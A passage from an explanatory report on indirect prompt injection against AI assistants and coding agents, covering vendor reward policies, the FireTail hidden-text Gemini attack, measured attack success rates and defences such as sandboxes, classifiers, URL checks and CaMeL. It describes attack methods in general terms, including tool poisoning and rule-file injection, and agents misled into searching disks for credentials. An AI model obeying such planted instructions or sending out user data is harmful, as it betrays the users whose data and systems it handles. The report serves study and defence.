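The argument has force because a document is supposed to affect its own summary, and a one-sided report will produce a one-sided summary without any attack. It would also be hard to run a reward programme on any other basis. Google gave three reasons in 2024 for excluding jailbreaks: a model may have infinitely many, reviewers can't easily tell whether two are the same, and most affect only the session of the user who typed them. Indirect injections are just as numerous and hard to tell apart, but they don't stay in the attacker's session. Google's reasons therefore support a limit on payments better than they support the claim that nobody else is harmed.

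The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a product with a "summarise" button promises a summary, and a false malware warning isn't one. Google also has a help page on how Gemini protects users from prompt injection, which a customer could easily take as a promise. A vendor can reply that a defence which makes attacks harder is not a guarantee. Gavish, of Google's generative AI security team, writes that indirect injection "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." This fits David C's view that the weakness may never go away, and it means users shouldn't read the help page as a guarantee.

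Critics of the third premise say that people rely on what an assistant tells them, as the manager did when she booked her venue because of a summary. Vendors can answer that models also make mistakes without an attacker, that a person still decides what to do, and that the teams who work on accuracy are better placed to deal with wrong answers. But an attacker chooses the error, and can try to make the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number, which a model is unlikely to invent by accident.

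Another objection is that harmless output can become harmful when the vendor adds a feature. Rehberger expected this in both Docs and Colab, and in Colab he was right. Vendors answer that they have to rate the product they have released and can't pay for damage that a future feature might cause. This is reasonable for rewards and severity scores, but it is a poor reason to close the report, because someone then has to remember it when the feature arrives. Google avoided that risk in Colab by fixing the image flaw early.

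A vendor may still use a report after closing it. Gavish describes a catalogue in which Google reproduces each new attack, checks whether it is a duplicate, records its technique and impact, and assigns it to someone. The catalogue includes attacks that researchers have published elsewhere, so a finding that earned no reward could still lead to a better defence. Outsiders can't see which findings it contains or what happened to them.

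### FireTail's hidden text in Gemini

In 2025, Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, reported an attack on Gemini that Google declined to fix. The attacker sends an email that looks normal but contains instructions the recipient can't see. When she asks Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini also reads the hidden instructions and may tell her, for example, that her computer is compromised and that she should call a certain number. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, Google regarded this as social engineering (deceiving a person rather than exploiting a software flaw) and therefore as the user's responsibility.

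Under both Google's and Microsoft's rules, the false warning is a content problem because it doesn't take data from the mailbox or change the account. Google's phishing category doesn't clearly cover it, since that category concerns HTML planted on a Google site rather than a sentence in a summary. Google is also right that the harm depends on persuasion, because the user has to believe the warning and make the phone call.

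"Social engineering" is still a poor description of how the warning reaches her. In ordinary phishing, she can read the suspicious message and check who sent it. Here the instructions are invisible and the warning appears in Gemini's own reply, so the usual advice to read emails carefully doesn't help. She could protect herself only by distrusting summaries or not asking for them.

Google's possible defenses depended on how the text was hidden. The report concerned "ASCII smuggling", which normally means writing with invisible characters. Software can remove most of these before the model receives the email, or warn the user, as VS Code usually did when Rehberger hid instructions from Copilot's users the same way. A filter has to keep the invisible characters that help form emoji or join letters in certain scripts, but it doesn't have to judge what the text means. TechRadar instead describes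 white text in font size zero, which consists of ordinary letters. To catch that, the software would have to compare what the model receives with what the reader sees.

Either measure would stop only hidden instructions. An attacker could still put visible ones at the bottom of a long email that the user asks the assistant to summarise instead of reading it herself. This supports Google's view that removing the characters wouldn't fix the weakness, but it doesn't justify leaving them in, because a careful reader could notice visible instructions.

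TechRadar also warns that hidden instructions could make AI agents send sensitive data out of the inbox, but it describes no test in which this happened. Under the rules Google announced in October 2025, a working demonstration of that theft in Gmail would count as sensitive data exfiltration, with a reward of up to $15,000.

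## How often models obey injected instructions, and what training and filtering change

An injection has to work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's reward programme, and most fall far short of that. In a public competition with results published in March 2026, people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead AI agents, and roughly 3 per cent succeeded. Other tests found attack success rates of 0.2, 50 and 87 per cent. These figures can all be correct because the tests gave attackers different advantages and counted success differently.

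### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had an ordinary task, a place where an outsider could add text, and a harmful action related to the task. In one, a user asks for her urgent emails, and an attacker has planted a marketing email meant to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

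To succeed in 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action, which software checked, and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user, which a language model judged. The organisers applied only the first check in seven other scenarios and only the second in two.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were 4.82 per cent for tool use, 3.13 per cent for screen use and 2.51 per cent for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios, which they built from real coding sessions, resembled material from the models' safety training, so the lower rate for coding is weak evidence that coding assistants are safer.

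The concealment requirement lowered the published rates substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply met the concealment requirement in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 suggests that it acted in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its published rate. The higher figures are more useful to a company that mainly wants to know whether its files would be leaked.

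The paper calls its results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the average success rate also counts beginners' attempts and discarded drafts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often. Contestants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and nearly 13 per cent of those submissions succeeded.

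The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Of these, 2.5 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from attempts on weaker models, so the rerun was an easy test for a strong model.

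An attack that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again on that model at least half the time. Anyone can open an account with a public assistant and test attacks on it. Once an attacker has found text that works, the chance of success against the next user may be closer to 50 per cent than to 0.5 per cent, provided that user's assistant is in a similar situation.

### Tests on coding editors

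AIShellJack, a set of automated tests, produced much higher success rates on coding editors, from 41 to 84 per cent. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They put 314 sets of malicious instructions into coding rule files, gave each assistant a normal programming task and recorded the commands it ran. The tests covered Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 on five real codebases, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

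An attacker instructed one assistant to find cloud credentials without specifying how. The assistant began searching the entire disk, then switched to the user's home folder because the full search was inefficient. Turning off the assistant's terminal didn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant could still write a harmful command into source code that the developer would later run.

These rates are many times the competition's 2.51 per cent for coding, but the two tests differ. AIShellJack used rule files, which assistants are meant to obey, and didn't require the assistant to hide what it had done. It also used prepared attacks, while the competition's rate included every failed attempt. The Cursor version tested is older than the release that fixed CurXecute, so the results apply to the products of mid-2025.

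In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning, which means planting instructions in an MCP tool's description. They wanted a description that would make a coding agent run a harmful command whatever the user asked. They had a language model rewrite the description for up to 20 rounds, scoring each version on a few sample questions. The model could usually consult the agent's system prompt, since the prompts of many coding products have leaked.

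One study tested simulated versions of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae, built from leaked prompts and run on Claude 4 Sonnet. It tested each with ten commands and ten new questions per command.

| Condition | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated agents, eight sample questions | 87% |
| The same descriptions in the real products | 50% |
| The same descriptions in simulated agents running other models | 26% |
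| Simulated agents, two sample questions, exact system prompt | 70% |
| Simulated agents, two sample questions, a related public prompt | 71% |
| Simulated agents, two sample questions, no system prompt | 20% |

An outdated prompt was as useful to the attacker as the exact one, so a vendor gains little by changing its prompt after a leak. The simulations overstated the danger. An older, handwritten attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time in simulation but only 2 per cent in the real products, which suggests that the products had defences the simulations lacked. QueryIPI's 50 per cent success rate in real products is still high, but it applies only to users who have already connected the attacker's tool.

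### Where "over 85 per cent" comes from

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and includes no experiments of its own. According to its abstract, attacks succeed more than 85 per cent of the time against the best defences when attackers adapt. Articles about coding assistants often repeat the figure without these conditions.

The body of the review instead ties the number to MCPSecBench, a test of 17 types of attack on systems that use MCP, in which more than 85 per cent of the attacks compromised at least one major platform. If the percentage refers to the types, at least 15 of the 17 worked somewhere. An attack that succeeded against only one platform would still count. The figure therefore shows how many kinds of attack can work, but it can't be used to estimate how often a particular assistant obeys an injection.

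The review includes a table on attackers who adapt, which it credits to Nasr and colleagues. The table lists six detection systems that let through fewer than 12 per cent of attacks in their original tests. When attackers adjusted their text to the detector, between 78 and 93 per cent of attacks got through. The average is about 86 per cent, which may be the basis for the abstract's claim, but two of the six rates are below 85. Elsewhere the review says that Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 defences they studied more than 90 per cent of the time, which doesn't fit the table. The broad finding, that a detector can perform much worse on new attacks than on old ones, is more dependable than any of these second-hand percentages.

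### What the vendors report

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, in which the developer describes its testing of the model, has the lowest published attack success rates among these tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

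Anthropic reported its rivals' results as well as its own. According to TechFeed, it developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked widely, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had no room left to improve. Given its developers and subject, the new benchmark may have grown out of the public competition, whose organisers gave participating companies the attacks on their own models. If so, part of the progress may be due to familiarity with the attacks.

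Anthropic's results in browser tests also improved. VentureBeat reports that, in a May 2026 system card, browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without the product's safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Zero successes in a random sample of that size would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and these scenarios aren't a random sample of real attacks. Attackers will look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't include.

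OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that it covers known attacks on connectors and gives a robustness score, where higher is better. Even if inverted, the score isn't comparable to Anthropic's attack success rates, because Anthropic's browser tests used an attacker that could adapt.

Successful attacks from the independent competition worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent on the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

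All three companies have since released newer models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and three additions to Gemini 4 in that month. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the card for those two models has a section on injection in agents. That section is a good starting point for anyone choosing a Claude model now.

### One model, many rates

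Results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, show how much the measured rate of obeying injected instructions depends on the test. The browser figures come from Anthropic, and the 63 per cent figure comes from Gray Swan's older benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
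| Public competition | All attempts, including failed drafts | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Scenarios in which at least one attack worked | 35.1% |
| Rerun of successful attacks | Fixed attacks, most of them from weaker models | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's older benchmark | One strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's older benchmark | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63.0% |
| Browser, adaptive attacker | Model without safeguards | 8.0% |
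| Browser, adaptive attacker | Model with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

A marketing department could cite 0.5 per cent and a critic 63 per cent, and both figures would be real. Comparing two models requires the same attacks, number of attempts, definition of success and safeguards.

Tests with similar names can also differ. Opus 4.5 scored 8.0 per cent in a browser without safeguards, and Opus 4.8 scored 31.5 per cent six months later, where a higher score is worse. Anthropic had probably made the test harder, since the May 2026 results show the rate falling from one generation to the next, starting with Sonnet 4.6 at 50.7 per cent.

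Attack success also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time. WorkOS concludes that injection depends on the setting rather than the model. In the browser results, however, different models scored very differently in the same setting, so the model matters too.

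### What repetition does to a small chance

If each injection attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 per cent. For *n* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. Real results tend to rise more slowly than these calculated values. The Opus 4.6 result comes from VentureBeat's account of the model's system card.

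| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

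This gap would be expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within a few attempts, and later attempts mostly involve scenarios where the model keeps resisting. Against Opus 4.6, more than a fifth of scenarios had no successful attack after 200 attempts. Repeating the same text can help an attacker even less. QueryIPI set the agents to choose the most probable output every time, so a second identical attempt would usually have ended like the first.

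Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because attackers learn from earlier attempts. During the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the models didn't become harder to beat as the obvious ideas ran out. Against some models, successes came faster once a contestant found a template that worked widely. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A defender who assumes independence could therefore overestimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying similar ideas and underestimate it from one who studies each failure.

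### Training the model to rank its sources

Models learn a priority order among instruction sources from examples in which the sources conflict. For example, a system message might instruct the model to summarise web pages, and one of the pages might contain an instruction to email someone. Training rewards the summary and penalises the email. The examples also need to include harmless requests from lower-ranking sources, or the model would learn to refuse too much. Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of training, with a ranking similar to the one used for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

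Maloyan and Namiot cite Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, blocked 88 per cent of injections, and they warn that the figure came from the company's internal benchmark. The newer rates for Opus 5 are far better, but vendors combine several methods, so a finished model's score can't show how much its ranking training contributed.

The competition suggests that training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on a hard science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5 and 4.8 per cent respectively. Across all 13 models, the more capable ones were only slightly harder to mislead, and with so few models that pattern could be chance.

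Ranking instructions by priority can't help when the attacker's text arrives with a high rank, so rule files and prefilled links are especially useful places to plant it.

Adversarial training goes further by showing the model actual attacks. One method, SecAlign, gives the model two answers to a prompt that contains an injection, one that does what the user wanted and one that obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Maloyan and Namiot report that SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 96 to 2 per cent in its developers' tests.

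Meta's SecAlign-70B was one of the open models in the public competition, where people could invent new attacks and watch the results. Dziemian and colleagues found that these models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. SecAlign's underlying model may also have been weaker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training method. Still, its 2 per cent result against known attacks didn't predict well how it would perform against several hundred people competing for prizes.

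The reruns suggest this is partly because attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones, so training on a public collection of easy attacks may do little to improve a strong model's resistance. Useful training examples have to come from attacks on the model itself, and people must keep finding new attacks as it improves.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer can also change how outside text looks to the model. Microsoft's Spotlighting does this by putting boundaries around the text, adding a mark throughout it or encoding it. The system prompt then tells the model never to follow instructions in that text. This needs no retraining, but it works only if the model obeys the system prompt. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, user-like wording outweighed a tool label, which explains why the model may not.

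StruQ, another research system, combines marking with training. It sends the developer's prompt and outside data through separate channels and trains the model to take instructions only from the first. Maloyan and Namiot report attack success rates below 2 per cent, but only for attacks that nobody had optimised against the system, so the figure excludes the attackers a defender should worry about most.

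Companies that use someone else's model through an online service usually can't train it and have to rely on the system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested security rules written from known attacks. Across six models, the rules reduced the share of harmful coding tasks that agents carried out from 67.4 to 43.6 per cent. With Llama Guard 3, a separate filtering model, the share was 42.7 per cent. Agents given the rules refused only 0.14 per cent of 731 legitimate tasks on safety grounds.

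The harmful request was the task itself in these tests, so they are only indirect evidence about instructions planted in a file. They also didn't include attacks tailored to the rules. Rephrasing the requests to give the agent a persona was enough to remove much of the protection against harmful commands.

### Classifiers and their false alarms

A classifier can screen an email before the assistant reads it, or check the assistant's reply or proposed tool call afterwards. Unlike marking, this doesn't rely on the assistant to ignore injected instructions, because the surrounding software can remove the email or stop the call.

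Among the best published results are those of PromptArmor, a research detector unrelated to the security company of the same name. Maloyan and Namiot report in their review that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of injections and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless texts. Another design, which uses extra AI agents as guards, stopped all 55 types of attack in its test. But Maloyan and Namiot note that evidence on PromptArmor against adaptive attackers is limited, and the six detectors in their table also looked good before attackers adapted. Classifiers deployed by Microsoft and Google failed to stop EchoLeak and Miggo's calendar invitation.

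Anthropic's results show that safeguards around a model can still help against an attacker who adapts. In its browser test of Opus 4.5, the original safeguards only reduced the attack success rate from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Safeguards help less when attackers keep trying. After 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

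False alarms matter because almost everything an assistant reads is harmless. Suppose a company's assistants read a million items, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless items would probably catch all ten. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless items, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

A stricter filter doesn't necessarily catch more attacks. Xie and colleagues tested two filters that flag statistically unusual text, with the threshold set at the median score of real tool descriptions, so about half of those would be flagged. The filters caught none of the malicious descriptions, which read more fluently than the real ones.

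## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey an injection, but a company can't count on them to stop every one, so it can also limit what a successful injection achieves. Microsoft (2025) calls a defence probabilistic if it only lowers the chance of an attack, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but they don't exist for every problem. For example, nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injected text.

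OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive her, so her employer's software caps refunds regardless of what she believes. Similar limits on an assistant remove a permission or block an output channel. They mostly take effect at stages four and five of an attack, after the model has complied.

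### Images, links and web addresses

Many of the thefts in earlier sections ended with a browser loading an image, so vendors often start by restricting image loading. Google explained in June 2025 that Gemini's software finds external image URLs in a reply and doesn't load them. The user loses only some pictures from the web.

Google gave this as the reason EchoLeak couldn't work on Gemini in Workspace or the Gemini app. But in the same month, Noma reported GeminiJack, an attack that sent data out of Gemini Enterprise in an image address. OpenAI had a similar gap when it added its first check on addresses to ChatGPT in December 2023 but left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

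Some products allow images only from approved sites, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through sites Microsoft had approved. Redirects are another weakness, because a link to a trusted site can immediately forward the browser elsewhere.

For these reasons, OpenAI now checks the exact address instead of the site, as its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records addresses it finds on the public web. Before ChatGPT fetches an address by itself, the software looks it up in that record. The address of a news article will probably be there, but an address that the model has just built, with the user's salary at the end, won't be. If the address is missing, ChatGPT has to look for another source or warn the user that the link may contain information from her conversation.

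A harmless page that the crawler hasn't found, such as a private booking link, can trigger the same warning. OpenAI expects fewer false alarms than a strict list of approved sites would cause, but gives no figures.

Even with the check, an assistant can reveal small amounts of information through which public addresses it visits. Rehberger suggests stopping the assistant from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session, which would slow the leak but not prevent it. He also expects that some of OpenAI's developers won't know about the check and will build features without it.

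Other software can make the request too. PromptArmor warns that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram load previews of links in messages, so an assistant that replies there can leak data before anyone clicks. Willison had admired how Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude guarded against data theft, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had bypassed that protection. No check on addresses would have stopped Miggo's attack through Google Calendar.

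### Less access to begin with

Microsoft advises developers to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs, and to remove each one after use. An assistant that finds free meeting times has to read the calendar, but it doesn't have to search the user's mail or create events. Without permission to create events, it couldn't have carried out Miggo's attack. The drawback is that when the user does want an event in her calendar, she must grant the permission again or create the event herself.

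Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot can also attach sensitivity labels to files and stop Copilot from summarising the labelled ones. The block works however persuasive the planted text is, but it also applies to the user's own requests and doesn't protect unlabelled confidential files.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) explains that in Google's Chrome Enterprise, an employee's AI agent can't reach or export data that the employee herself has no right to. This helps against an employee who tries to get around the rules through her agent. But it does little against an injection, because the attacker wants the access she already has, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem.

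Chrome's agent has a narrower limit that depends on the task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes giving each session one set of websites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If the user asks for a cheap kettle, the agent may need to open two shops but not her webmail, even though she is logged in to it. The browser also hides from the agent any content embedded from unrelated sites, such as adverts, which stops some planted text at stage one.

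A model still selects the relevant sites, but it is not shown the web pages, so planted text can't reach it directly. The browser then enforces the selection. The first release simplified the design by tracking only the sites where the agent could act. Neither version removes a hostile review on the kettle shop's own page.

Secrets need to be kept away from agents that read public issues on GitHub. The direct way to do this is to run the agent in a job without credentials for changing the project, and have separate software post its answer. The agent still needs an API key to reach the model, but the surrounding software can hold the key where commands run by the agent can't read it. This setup makes the job more complicated, and the agent can no longer fix anything on its own.

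According to *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities*, a post on a developer's personal blog, the three vendors affected by Comment and Control mostly responded by cleaning pull request details before the agent read them. If that is all they did, they have only added another text filter, and an injection that gets past it can still reach the secrets.

### Sandboxes and settings files

A coding agent is much less useful if it can't run commands, so developers often run its commands in a sandbox rather than block them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent that can read every file and reach any server can send out the user's login keys. An agent with no direct network access but unrestricted access to the disk could change other programs' files, escape from the sandbox and get network access.

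Claude Code's sandbox lets the user choose which folders and servers the agent can use. Within those limits, the agent can run commands without asking, which saves the user many interruptions. But the user must configure each new capability, and allowing work that needs the wider network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover its built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks, all of which run directly on the user's machine. To contain those too, a developer has to isolate the whole program, for instance in a virtual machine. Even then, an agent that can reach any server at all can leak whatever it can read.

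Codex's network settings illustrate the last point. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a screen where developers can turn on internet access, list the permitted domains and restrict the kinds of request. Allowing only requests that fetch pages would block uploads, but a page's address can carry data too. A permitted domain may also host strangers' accounts, as Hugging Face did in Novee's attack on Claude Code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a misled agent can send confidential data in a plausible message because the sandbox checks only whether the program may send mail.

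A sandbox also offers little protection if the agent can edit the settings that define it. After the attacks on Copilot and Cursor, vendors required approval for changes to particular files, but researchers found other exploitable files that the requirement didn't cover. Making the whole settings folder read-only is easier to get right than listing individual files, though developers who want the assistant's help with their settings then have to copy in the changes themselves.

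Write protection doesn't help when the dangerous file is already in the project. The same blog describes CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in versions of Cursor before 2.5. An attacker could hide a second Git repository, with its own hook, inside a project. When Cursor's agent ran an ordinary Git command in that repository, the hook ran the attacker's program. Cursor fixed this by limiting Git commands to the main repository and checking where hooks were stored.

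### What an approval has to show

Sending an email is risky but too useful to forbid, so many assistants ask the user first. This helps only if the user can tell what they are approving. When Claude for Excel asked to add a chart, it didn't show the address the chart would contact. Notion AI asked about an outside site after the data had already gone there.

When ChatGPT's link check finds that an action would send information from the conversation to an outsider, OpenAI says ChatGPT either blocks the action or shows the user that information and asks her to confirm. This is much better than asking only whether to continue, because she can see her own salary in the request. The request should also show the destination and where it came from. In the earlier example of the supplier's contract, "Send the contract to your supplier?" is easy to approve. She would have a reason to call the supplier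 if the request also showed the new address and said that it came from this morning's email and that she had never used it before.

In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This works well for one message, but a user with a hundred drafts to review would soon stop reading them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of such requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

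| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier, same commands | 89% |

The testers were working in an unfamiliar project with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and an attacker would try to disguise the command. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of these requests, so an independent repeat of the study would be useful. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is what one would expect if people stop reading after a while.

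Users of the same product reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read a request when it is rare and they care about the answer. It doesn't show that they are looking for danger, since many of them probably just want a different plan.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to grant broader permissions. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. A user who adds such a rule to avoid approving a test also lets the agent run any program in that language that a planted instruction later leads it to write. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

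An approval should therefore cover one action, with specific contents and a specific destination, and expire afterwards. Microsoft (2025) warned that after a rug pull, a user's old approval covers a version of the tool she has never seen. Similarly, if she lets the assistant send emails for the rest of the session because the first one was fine, an injection in the next document can use that permission.

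Software can also misjudge the scope of a user's consent. In a test of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted during real work, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request as consent to overwrite the project's history.

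Approving actions one at a time means more requests, which makes developers more likely to approve them out of habit. Asking less often about actions that can't do much harm reduces this problem. If a sandbox confines routine commands, the developer can save her attention for the few that send data out of the sandbox or change something outside it.

Anthropic has automated most of the decisions. In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, a classifier checks the riskier tool calls. The classifier is a model, so it isn't guaranteed to judge every call correctly. But it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text planted in a file never reaches it directly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

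### Plans that planted text can't change

A user who confirms an action often has to guess whether an outsider influenced it. Some newer designs make the software track this. They build on an idea Willison proposed in 2023, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises. One model plans the work and calls tools but never reads outside text, while another reads outside text but has no tools. Planted text then can't add an action to the plan, but it can still corrupt the details. For example, the reading model might extract the attacker's email address instead of the right one.

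CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with the details by recording where each piece of data came from. It works like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step needs something from outside text, the reading model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result with tags for its source and for who may read it.
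4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the rules for that tool.

Suppose the contractor adds a line to the shared meeting notes, asking any assistant to send the payroll file to his private address. When the finance director asks for a summary of the notes, the assistant makes a plan from her request with two steps, reading and summarising. The contractor's line can't add a third step, so the assistant doesn't send the file.

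Now suppose she asks the assistant to email the payroll file to the accountant, whose address is in the notes. This time the plan includes an email, but the contractor has replaced the accountant's address with his own.

| Data | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's address | Meeting notes, which outsiders can edit | Everyone with access to the notes |
| Payroll file | The director's private folder | The director and the accountant |

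The company has a rule that when a recipient's address comes from a document outsiders can edit, its email tool may send a file only to someone who already has the right to read it. The contractor doesn't have that right, so the interpreter blocks the email. It would have allowed the accountant's real address. The block doesn't depend on either model recognising the line as an attack, or on the director noticing a strange address.

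The rule would not catch a false launch date in a summary, since the director is allowed to read the notes and the contractor is allowed to write in them. It could also block legitimate work, for example if the company had just hired an accountant and nobody had updated the permissions. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them current.

Fixing the plan in advance is a drawback when the steps depend on what the assistant reads. If the director asks the assistant to deal with whatever her emails request, the planning model can't set out the steps until something has read the emails. A developer could let the reading model suggest steps, but that would let strangers influence the plan again.

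*Operationalizing CaMeL* also finds a technical weakness. Even restricted Python has features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where data will flow. The paper notes a practical advantage too, which is that CaMeL doesn't alter the model, so a company can use it with a model it rents from someone else.

Microsoft has released a related system, FIDES, for developers who build their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental. Each item the agent reads has a trust label and a confidentiality label, and the strictest labels apply to everything that follows. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public issue with planted instructions and follows them by opening a file of secrets. Opening the file marks the session as private. When the agent then tries to post the secrets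 as a comment, the software blocks the call because the comment tool accepts only public material.

Developers have to label their own sources, and FIDES treats an unlabelled one as trusted and public, so a single forgotten label could let an attack through. Labels can also spread too far, because once the agent has read one stranger's issue, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the issue from the context. A developer can set FIDES to require a person's approval for each blocked call, but if blocks were frequent, people would approve them out of habit, as before.

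### Meta's Rule of Two

Rebuilding an assistant around CaMeL is a large job. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, partly inspired by Willison's, for developers who are deciding what an agent should be able to do. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
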